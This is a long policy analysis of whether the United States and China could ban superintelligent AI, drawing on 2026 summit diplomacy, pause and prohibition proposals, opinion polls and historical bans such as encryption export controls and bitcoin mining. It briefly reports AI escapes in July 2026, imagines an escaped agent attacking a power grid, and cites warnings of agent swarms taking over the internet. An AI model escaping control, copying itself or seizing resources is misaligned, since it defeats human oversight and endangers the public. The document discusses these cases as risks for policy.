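On 24 September, a few hours before he met Xi in Washington, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Prosecutors can deter a company that fears punishment, but they normally act after the harm, and supporters of a ban on strong AI fear irreversible harm.

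Five days later he and the heads of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes internal and external reviews of the companies' technology. According to the Indian business channel NDTV Profit, the companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". No court could enforce it. It also doesn't limit what the companies may build, so a company could keep every promise in it and still train a superintelligence. But the accord does show that Trump, two weeks after calling the fears a hoax, would accept outside checks on AI companies if the companies agreed to them.

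On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the government's personnel office, according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). RadarOnline is a tabloid, but it quotes Trump's posts directly. Trump tasked the group with ensuring that America continues to lead the world. He did not mention looking into dangerous models, though a group with an intelligence chief and a consumer-protection regulator could also do that.

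The RadarOnline headline comes from a post that Trump wrote within days of the November midterm elections. He almost certainly meant that he was "100 percent in favor" of data centers, because he goes on to promise to work with the many states that want to become rich "by having them", which states can't do with superintelligences. He also says that only foolish leaders would refuse. A reader who uses the scientists' definition of superintelligence could mistake the post for an endorsement of machines that surpass humanity. The post is good evidence that Trump wants more data centers, but weak evidence of his view on systems that exceed people at most tasks, because he uses the same words for all AI.

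In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump made his firmest statement against regulation, saying the United States would not allow anything that would control or stifle AI. He had first said the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*.

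Reports differ on one word of what Trump told the APEC summit in China. News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", as do Asianet Newsable, Korea JoongAng Daily and Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Business Standard has "robust regulation". The words sound somewhat alike, so a reporter may have misheard. "Globalist" is more likely, because several news agencies have it and Trump was addressing foreign leaders. Unlike "robust", "globalist" taken alone would leave room for strict American rules. But Trump went on to reject "anything to control or stifle" the technology, which covers a domestic ban as well as a treaty.

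However, he objects much more to limits on American developers than to limits on their rivals. Business Standard notes that days before the speech, his Commerce Department had tightened access to American AI chips to keep computing power from China.

The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) reports that his officials are also divided over whether to regulate AI, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favours modest, voluntary safeguards. An adviser who wanted stronger measures could cite the June ban as a precedent. This suggests that policy could shift quickly after another incident, though not that a president is likely to sign a ban on superintelligence.

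### Xi's call for human control

During his visit to the White House, Xi said that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to ensure that AI is "always under human control". An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the remark reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. Xi accepted that the two countries would compete, but said they should compete within bounds, as in a race where each keeps catching up with the other.

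The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) presented the summit as a contrast between Xi, who urged safeguards, and Trump, who resisted curbs. The two did differ in tone, but a difference in policy is harder to find, because Xi proposed no limit on training, no banned capability and no date by which anyone should stop. His call, like the Chinese official documents on loss of control, is compatible with building ever larger models.

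Xi's other speeches are more about growth. In 2025 he told APEC that AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair" and promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization to work on governance rules and technical standards (Xi, *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future*, 2025). A year later in Shenzhen, he asked business leaders to cooperate more on AI as a source of growth, according to Gulf News' *Chinese President calls for stronger AI cooperation at APEC CEO Summit 2026* (2026). On 19 November, at the same meeting where Trump attacked regulation, Xi called AI an engine of growth and urged its broad application, but didn't repeat the phrase about human control (Xi, *Building an Asia-Pacific Community*, 2026).

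Trump's claim that China also wanted to leave AI where it was is therefore closer to the truth than the headlines suggested, at least on limits to development. China does want more say over how other countries govern AI, and the new organisation would give it some. Xi may also be willing to accept limits he has not proposed in public. A leader who believes his country is behind has some reason to let the other side propose limits first, because his own proposal might look like an attempt to slow down the country that is ahead.

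### What the two governments have agreed

In Washington, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which describes the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" as a forum for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese account is similar but emphasizes harm more. Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse and abuse. The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the official English text of Xi's speech eight weeks later still used "artificial intelligence".

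Earlier that week, Bessent had said that Washington wanted the two countries to notify each other of incidents and agree on common goals and threats. Before the summit began, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, predicted a hotline. He thought its usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese power grid, a hotline could matter a great deal, because Beijing might otherwise think the attack was deliberate. But a hotline helps only once something has gone wrong, and neither side has to tell the other what it is training.

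CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed an AI safety channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. There were no major breakthroughs, but analysts saw value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. People who later wanted to negotiate limits on AI would at least have contacts in the other government.

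The second agreement came out of the hour-long meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, shows that he described the agreement in more than one way. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said that AI should not carry out "major military actions" autonomously, and later said that no one should launch major operations without a human. The first description would cover a drone that chooses its own target, but the later ones might not.

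It still goes beyond what President Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it restricts only one use of AI and does not limit its development. An army could keep an officer in the chain of command and still give that officer a system far more capable than any person. Bessent said that competition between the countries would not affect the agreement, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

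Neither agreement would prevent anyone from training, keeping or publishing a model. As of early December, the next opportunity for an agreement is the G20 summit at Trump's resort in Miami in mid-December. Both leaders confirmed in September that they would meet there, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Trade will probably take up much of their time. The tariff truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and Reuters expects final decisions on tariff cuts at the Miami meeting. A consultant told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might prefer to start with something easy.

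### Prohibition and a slower pace

People who want governments to go further disagree about how far. Some want a legal ban on superintelligence. Others expect to build it, or something near it, and want more time to make it safe.

The best-known call for a prohibition is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. It lists concerns ranging from the loss of people's economic role and civil liberties to human extinction. The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon, Trump's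 former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. They did not include the head of any leading American AI laboratory.

The statement amounts to an open-ended pause on one class of system, because its conditions could one day be met. It leaves out who would decide that scientists agree and how to measure public support. Critics can also object that scientists may be unable to learn how to control a superintelligence without building systems that are close to superintelligent. Supporters can answer that this is a reason to study weaker models first, and that a company should not build a superintelligence if it cannot yet explain how it would control one.

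Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, want a stricter policy, a worldwide treaty that would let nobody gather more than a handful of advanced chips without international monitoring. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train modern AI systems without knowing how to choose the systems' goals. They expect that a superintelligence with goals even slightly different from ours would take the resources people need to live. If they are right, slowing development would only postpone the danger. Most of their critics doubt the argument that flawed goals would almost certainly lead to extinction. A reader who puts the chance at a few percent may still want strong precautions but will find it harder to accept so much surveillance.

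Amodei is among those who want AI development to slow down. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. According to Garekar's summary, he asked companies to stop competing for supremacy, accept outside scrutiny and slow down together, and asked democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with authoritarian powers such as China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella signalled agreement. The Indian news agency ANI reports that Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. These commitments matter more than the endorsements because outsiders can check whether the companies keep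 them.

An earlier letter suggests that signatures may predict very little about what developers will do. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory paused in response. Musk signed the letter, and less than four months later he announced his own AI company, xAI. A signatory may still be sincere, since a developer can want everyone to stop but be unwilling to stop first.

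| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All laboratories, or governments if they refused |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Not specified |
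| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Large-scale AI development outside international monitoring | Indefinitely | Countries around the world, by treaty |
| Amodei's essay, 2026 | Nothing outright; development would slow | Until safety work catches up | Companies, democratic governments and then their rivals |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is mostly a prohibition, and a company chief who supports Amodei may well oppose it. Counting everyone who is worried about AI as a supporter of a ban therefore exaggerates the support. Huang called the risks overblown, but Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, so he had at least as large a financial interest in the question as Amodei.

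Some eminent Chinese scientists have also asked for limits. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, and several colleagues joined Hinton and Bengio in proposing red lines for AI. These included that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or seek power in improper ways. Such bans on capabilities and behaviour are closer to the Sanders-Casar bill than anything Xi has said. It is hard to tell from outside whether China's leadership listens to these scientists.

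### Opinion polls in both countries

Americans tend to favour caution about AI in polls, but how many favour a ban depends heavily on the question. In April 2023, soon after the letter appeared, the polling company YouGov asked about the six-month pause. In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked whether people worried more that the government would regulate AI too much or too little. Gallup ran a survey in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology. The Future of Life Institute published its own poll alongside the Statement on Superintelligence.

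Polls of Chinese opinion are fewer and less direct. The polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries, including China and the United States, about the benefits of AI products. The Center for Long-term AI, a research group in Beijing, surveyed Chinese respondents on the 2023 pause letter.

| Pollster | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023; more than 20,000 US adults | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% in favour |
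| Pew | August 2024; 5,410 US adults | Whether government regulation will go too far or not far enough | 58% not far enough; 21% too far |
| Gallup | April–May 2025; 3,128 US adults | Safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or the fastest development with fewer rules | 80% for the rules; 9% for speed |
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025; 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% only once proven safe, or never; 5% as fast as possible |
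| Ipsos | April–May 2024; online samples in 32 countries | Whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | Agree: 83% in China, 39% in the United States |
| Center for Long-term AI | April 2023; 566 people in China | A six-month pause on training beyond GPT-4 | About 27% in favour |

Chance matters little in the larger American polls. For a random sample of 2,000 people and a result of 64%, the usual margin of error is

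1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.021,

or about two percentage points. The wording matters far more. The 64% in the Future of Life Institute's poll combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once someone had proved it safe, and only the first group wants a permanent ban. "Proven safe" also makes caution easy to choose, since few people would ask for a dangerous machine. None of the questions mentioned 20-year prison sentences, the loss of products that people already use, or a China that carries on alone.

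The institute wanted a ban, so it had an interest in the result of its survey. Gallup's partner had, if anything, the opposite interest, but its survey also found that a large majority wanted safety rules even if they slowed AI development. This agreement makes it more credible that Americans want rules. About four in five people in the Gallup survey also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Amodei and Trump could both cite that survey, and voters who want both safety rules and a lead in AI may change their minds when a politician makes them choose.

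The Chinese figures suggest a public more favourable to AI, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Ipsos's online samples in China are more urban, educated and prosperous than the population as a whole. Someone who likes a translation app may also still fear superintelligence. The Beijing survey did include a question about a pause, but it was small and its respondents were not a random sample of the country. About nine in ten of them also wanted a safety and ethics framework for large models, so opposition to a pause did not mean indifference to danger. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Since the Communist Party faces no competitive election, even a reliable majority for a ban would put less pressure on Xi than on an American president.

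All these surveys predate the escapes of July 2026, which may have made people in either country more cautious. They also measure what people prefer but not how much they care, which legislators need to know. Voters who would like a ban but vote based on food prices give Congress little reason to pass one.

### Votes on data centers

Most of the local ballot measures of November 2026 ended in restrictions on data centers, by Landes's count. These votes are better evidence of how much people care, because voters had to turn out and the results had consequences. ABC News reported in September, before the vote, that people in both parties were complaining about water supplies, lost farmland and rising electricity bills, and that candidates from both were distancing themselves from data centers while Trump continued to support them.

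These votes don't necessarily show support for a ban on strong AI. A resident who likes chatbots can still vote against a data center because it is noisy and raises her bills, especially if the company can build it two counties away and she can keep using the chatbot. Someone who fears superintelligence may vote for the same data center because the town needs the tax revenue.

A simple calculation shows how little the vote can reveal. Suppose that 40% of a town's voters want to ban superintelligence, that 80% of them vote to restrict a data center, and that 70% of the other voters do the same because of noise and bills. The measure passes with

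0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.74,

or 74% of the vote. Of the people who voted for it, 0.32 ÷ 0.74, or about 43%, want the ban, hardly more than in the town as a whole. The percentages are invented, but the result will be similar wherever people who don't care about superintelligence have strong reasons of their own to vote the same way.

The places that voted also aren't representative of the United States, which has more than 3,000 counties. Measures tend to reach the ballot where a company has proposed a site and opponents have organised against it. The votes do show that many people will oppose AI companies, and the president, when they face the costs locally. A campaign for a national ban might recruit some of them, but it would have to persuade them to worry about a danger unrelated to their electricity bills.

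## What earlier bans show

Governments have often tried to stop people from making, owning or spreading a technology, sometimes with lasting success. In computing, the United States restricted the export of encryption for about fifty years, and China banned bitcoin mining in 2021. The bans on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and human cloning were meant, like a ban on strong AI, to prevent something that many people thought should never happen.

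### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right secret number, called a key, can read it. After the Second World War nearly all its users were armed forces and governments, and the United States classed it as a munition. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) explains how the export controls worked. An exporter needed a separate licence for each product and customer. Getting one could take months, and a manufacturer who sold through dealers often didn't know who the customers were. Officials could refuse a sale even if the buyer could easily get the same thing from another country.

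The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, also wanted to control research. One of its employees warned an engineers' association that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The researchers gave the talk anyway, after Stanford consulted its lawyers. The NSA hoped a committee would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that authors send in their papers voluntarily.

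The government had much more success with products. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad. Making a second, stronger version for the home market was expensive, and foreign customers would know that theirs was weaker. Most companies therefore sold weak encryption to everyone, so the export rules limited what Americans could buy even though Congress had never regulated the use of encryption at home. Tencent and Moonshot may have made a similar choice in 2026 when they weakened their models' cyber abilities for all users.

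In 1992 the NSA agreed to quick approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could crack a 40-bit key in about a month. For a 56-bit key the same computer would have needed

2¹⁶ = 65,536 months,

or nearly 5,500 years. A limit on key length goes out of date, as a compute threshold does. It also failed to separate military from civilian uses. A bank that transfers a billion dollars needs encryption as strong as a general does.

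### The spread of PGP

In June 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, which encrypted email with keys much longer than the export rules allowed. Zimmermann recalls in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001) that he gave it to two friends to upload. One of them posted it to an internet discussion group with the label "US only". The label was only a request, though Zimmermann thought it controlled where the program would go. Volunteers around the world offered to help, and by September 1992 they had released a second version that ran on several kinds of computer and was available in about ten languages.

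The customs service then began a criminal investigation. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 and declined to give a reason, as IEEE Cipher's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* reports. A conviction might have deterred other programmers, but it could not have recovered the copies already in circulation.

PGP's supporters also found a legal way to export it. The rules of December 1996, quoted in Karn (1997), left printed source code uncontrolled but restricted the same code on a disk. Activists bought the next version's code as 12 printed volumes totalling 6,000 pages and took them to Norway to scan, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. More than 70 people spent over 1,000 hours turning the pages back into a program (Financial Cryptography, 2008), which went online at the University of Oslo in August 1997. IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* (1997)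 mentions that the code had already appeared on a Dutch site whose owners made no claim to have exported it legally, so the scanning was necessary only because the activists wanted to obey the law.

Somebody can get a large AI model out of the country by uploading it, which is how PGP first got out. Smuggling the model out in printed books would be impractical, because the 140-gigabyte file of a model with 70 billion weights would fill more than 90 million pages, at two characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page.

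### Why Washington relaxed the rules

The government gave way in stages:

- In late 1996 it moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, which weighs military risks against trade.
- In 1997 and 1998 companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In September 1998 officials relaxed the rules for such products further.
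- From January 2000 key length hardly mattered. Companies could sell most retail products abroad after a single review, and programmers could post open-source code as long as they told the government.
- In July 2000 it dropped licences for exports to the European Union and several other partners, a month after the Europeans had freed their own trade.

Diffie and Landau attribute the change mostly to the internet, which made businesses need encryption and made information harder to contain. Open-source programming mattered too, because there was often no company to hold responsible and foreigners could add encryption to an American program themselves. Foreign supply was also growing, and *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) reports that in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside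 the United States. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, which was no use to them if its encryption was weak. In Congress, a bill to free exports had passed five House committees when Vice President Al Gore announced the new policy in September 1999. The new rules also let the government avoid a final ruling in the *Bernstein* case.

Diffie and Landau opposed the encryption controls but say they succeeded for forty of their fifty years. In 2001 the U.S. Department of Commerce still argued that the remaining controls could be very effective, because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. The department was defending its own rules, but its reason is a good one. Officials could influence a few large manufacturers that had foreign sales to lose, but had no such influence over programmers who gave their work away.

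Frontier AI developers today are more like the manufacturers, because nobody can train a frontier model the way one programmer could write PGP, from published mathematics. But once a developer publishes the weights, the people who pass them on are more like the volunteers who spread PGP. The American rules of 2000 were also more lenient toward free release than commercial sale, as is China's draft on model weights. Under the American rules, a programmer only had to notify officials before posting code that was free for non-commercial use, but needed their approval to license it to a foreign customer.

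### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and the winner of each round receives new bitcoins. Hashrate is the number of guesses per second, and one exahash per second (EH/s) is 10¹⁸ guesses per second. Like AI training, mining needs a lot of chips and electricity. Before the ban, China had more bitcoin mining than any other country.

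Beijing ordered its crackdown on cryptocurrency mining in mid-2021. A notice that September forbade new mining projects and barred power companies from supplying miners, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). Because local officials can profit from a banned industry, the notice also made their success in preventing new projects count in assessments of their work on saving energy. In November the state planning commission said it would concentrate on industrial mining and state-owned miners, and consider punitive electricity prices for people who mined on cheap household power, according to Ouyang's *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (2021). In June 2022 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization gave data centers less than three weeks to search their own sites and return a signed promise not to mine. Those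 that broke the promise faced higher power prices and a mark on their credit record.

The best figures on the ban's effect come from Cambridge University's Centre for Alternative Finance. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, covers the period before the ban, and the centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) covers the months after it. Both use data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their work, which can see where their members connect from. In 2021 these pools represented about 37% of the world's hashrate. A mining-services company published more recent estimates in Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) and Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026). The company also uses data on machine sales and software (Hashrate Index, *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026), so its figures are not strictly comparable with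 Cambridge's.

| Date | China's share of world hashrate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Rauchs |
| April 2021 | 46% | Rauchs |
| July–August 2021, just after the ban | About 0% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| September 2021 | 22.29% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21.11% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | Hashrate Index |
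| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | Philpot |

The figure of zero was almost certainly wrong. The Cambridge researchers point out that nobody could have found or built hidden sites for more than a fifth of the world's mining in one month. They think many miners kept working and hid their location by connecting through foreign servers, then became confident enough to use Chinese ones. An official who relied on the August figures would have thought the ban had completely succeeded, just when miners were trying hardest to hide.

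China's share had also been falling for well over a year before the ban, so the ban doesn't explain the whole decline, though it did close or drive out a large part of the industry. The world's hashrate fell to 57 EH/s in late June 2021 but was above 190 EH/s by December, because miners moved their machines abroad and others expanded. By January 2022 the United States had nearly 38% of the total. Covert mining in China came to about 40 EH/s that month, more than in September 2021. Philpot puts it at 115 EH/s in 2026. Enforcement in the Xinjiang region has been reducing it, but China still ranks third in the world.

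Cryptocurrency mining is easier to hide than training a frontier model would be. Each mining machine works independently, so an owner can scatter machines among barns and small power stations, whereas the chips in a large training run exchange data constantly and normally sit together. Running copies of a finished model at many small sites would be closer to covert mining.

Beijing also gave up little by banning mining. In its notice, it said that mining contributed hardly anything to the economy, and told officials to distinguish it from cloud computing and other digital industries they should support. AI is one of the industries Beijing favours. A government can also exempt itself from a ban, as Venezuela's seems to have done. It reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, but Philpot cites a specialist who believes the state runs most of the country's mining machines.

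### Nuclear weapons and scarce material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids all but five of its members to have nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

Ignorance does not explain the low number, since the basic physics has been public for decades. The difficulty is the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as its rough measure of what a bomb requires. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is of this kind, so even perfect extraction would take

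25 ÷ 0.007 ≈ 3,600 kilograms

of natural uranium, along with an industrial plant to separate it. The other route, plutonium, requires a reactor and a plant to process the spent fuel. Inspectors can therefore count material, seal containers and compare a country's records with what they find.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop determined governments from building bombs. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret programme while inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared, and the world learned how far the programme had got only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then obtained wider inspection rights in countries that agreed to them. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

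The treaty also let members that gave up the bomb keep the right to nuclear power, and most of them had allies or neighbours whose restraint made their own easier. A ban on strong AI could similarly leave weaker systems legal. But the comparison applies only to training, because a thief who steals a model's weights can make as many copies as he likes, which he could not do with a stolen bomb.

### A treaty without inspectors

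The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or keep biological weapons, but it created no agency to check that they comply. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government signed the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons work, partly under cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, smallpox and other diseases for use in war. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme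 only in 1992.

A laboratory that makes vaccines has much of the equipment needed to make weapons, and a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large stock. In both respects, model weights are more like microbes than like uranium. Negotiators spent years on an inspection scheme for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Bush administration rejected their draft in 2001 because it believed that inspectors would miss violations and expose American companies' secrets. Any scheme for inspecting AI developers would meet the same two objections.

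Most countries nevertheless seem to have kept the convention. Biological weapons are slow and hard to aim, and they may infect the side that uses them, so most governments had little to gain by cheating. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty. The Soviet case shows how much a government could hide if it did see something to gain.

### Cloning and edited embryos

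Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned cloning human babies, and no one has produced credible evidence of a cloned child. The United States has no federal statute that expressly forbids cloning a child, although regulators claim authority over attempts and several states have bans. Cloning's low success rate may have done as much as the law to prevent it, since few doctors would accept such odds with women and children and few customers would pay for the attempt. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, the method that worked produced two surviving infants from 21 surrogate mothers.

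Germline editing changes an embryo's genes in a way its descendants can inherit. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Official Chinese guidelines forbade this, but no criminal law specifically covered it. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China has since made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

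The prosecution shows that Beijing will punish a prominent scientist for research it considers unacceptable, even under a law written for something else. But it came after the children were born, and officials seem to have learned of the experiment when the public did, from a journalist who found documents online and from He's own announcement. A scientist who tried harder to keep the work secret might have escaped notice for years.

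Since late 2015, the US Congress has added a clause to the annual budget that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to edit embryos for pregnancy. Nobody can lawfully start a trial without the agency's review, so the clause works as a ban. Commercial pressure to edit embryos has been weak so far, though it may be growing. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study embryo editing.

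### The cases compared

Training a frontier model and copying its weights need separate rows, because they have very different histories behind them.

| Activity | Can people copy it? | Scarce inputs | Can others see violations? | Reward for cheating | Did the ban hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting encryption (US) | Yes, at almost no cost | None | Public posting, yes; private copying, hardly | Large for companies | Largely for 40 years, then no |
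| Mining bitcoin (China) | Not without more machines | Mining machines, cheap power | Large sites, yes; small ones, poorly | Steady income | Partly |
| Building nuclear weapons | Designs, yes; material, no | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Often, with inspections | Very large for a threatened state | Mostly; nine states have them |
| Making biological weapons | Yes, microbes multiply | Few | Poorly | Small for most states | Mostly, with one huge violation |
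| Cloning a human | The method, with difficulty | Donated eggs, surrogate mothers, skill | Only if someone talks | Small | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Editing an embryo for pregnancy | The method, yes | Patients and a fertility clinic | Only if someone talks | Small so far | Mostly; one known violator |
| Training a frontier model | Not without repeating most of the work | Advanced chips, power, skilled staff | Large sites, probably | Very large | No ban to test |
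| Copying a model's weights | Yes, at almost no cost | None to copy; chips to run | Hardly | Large for a rival or a thief | No ban to test |

Training a frontier model most resembles building nuclear weapons, since both need scarce equipment at large sites. But more groups stand to gain from training one, because any company can sell what the model does, whereas a bomb is useful mainly to governments. Copying weights most resembles copying PGP, which the American government lost control of within days. The ban on biological weapons offers a little hope that bans can work even on things that are easy to copy, because most governments left these weapons alone when they saw no advantage in having them.

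The comparison cannot support precise conclusions. Even if each of the first four columns had only two possible answers, there would be 16 combinations, and the six historical cases can cover at most six of them. The cases are also not independent. The same Cold War governments negotiated both weapons treaties, and cloning and embryo editing involve many of the same scientists and clinics.

People also choose examples already knowing how each ban turned out, so they think of PGP if they expect bans to fail and cloning if they expect them to work. The examples can't include violations that nobody discovered. If the Soviet programme had not leaked anthrax and one of its scientists had not defected to Britain, historians might now consider the Biological Weapons Convention a complete success.

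### Restraint and usefulness

Katja Grace, an AI researcher who favours slowing down, argues in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) that people restrain technology far more often than talk of inevitable progress suggests. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, some medical research and human cloning. Many of these had buyers, but societies abandoned or delayed them anyway, sometimes for bad reasons. In 1974 biologists also paused certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, at the request of leading researchers. They lifted the pause about seven months later, after scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in California, and a large industry grew out of the work.

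The Montreal Protocol of 1987 may be the best example of restraint against commercial interest. Under it, countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer and that companies worldwide used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The treaty survived serious cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising since about 2012, and measurements from stations in Korea and Japan linked much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there cracked down, and emissions soon fell. But manufacturers had substitutes for CFCs, and illegal production released gas that instruments could detect, while a hidden copy of an AI model releases nothing similar.

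Sceptics answer that no government has permanently given up anything as useful as strong AI seems likely to be. The technologies on the lists were mostly dangerous, unpopular or easy to replace. No major country has renounced electricity or the computer, and one that had would have become poorer and weaker than its neighbours. Strong AI could raise output in nearly every industry and improve weapons and intelligence gathering, so a government that kept to a ban would give up both wealth and security. The end of the encryption controls supports the sceptics, because officials gave way when their rules began to hurt an industry the country depended on.

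This is a powerful argument about governments' will, but usefulness alone doesn't make a violation harder to detect. Like Trump's argument from economic growth, it is also weaker against a ban limited to superintelligence. If leaders believe they could control such a system, it is the most valuable thing their country could build in secret, and they would be more tempted to cheat than under any earlier ban. If they came to believe that it would escape their control, building it in secret would make as little sense to them as releasing a plague they had no vaccine for.

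## Measurements of how models spread and where they can run

Anyone can copy an AI model whose weights are public, but where they can run it depends on its size, and the largest open-weight models still need machines that few people own. A common objection to any ban on AI, that AI is just software that people can copy and run anywhere, is therefore only partly right.

### Copying and running 2.4 trillion parameters

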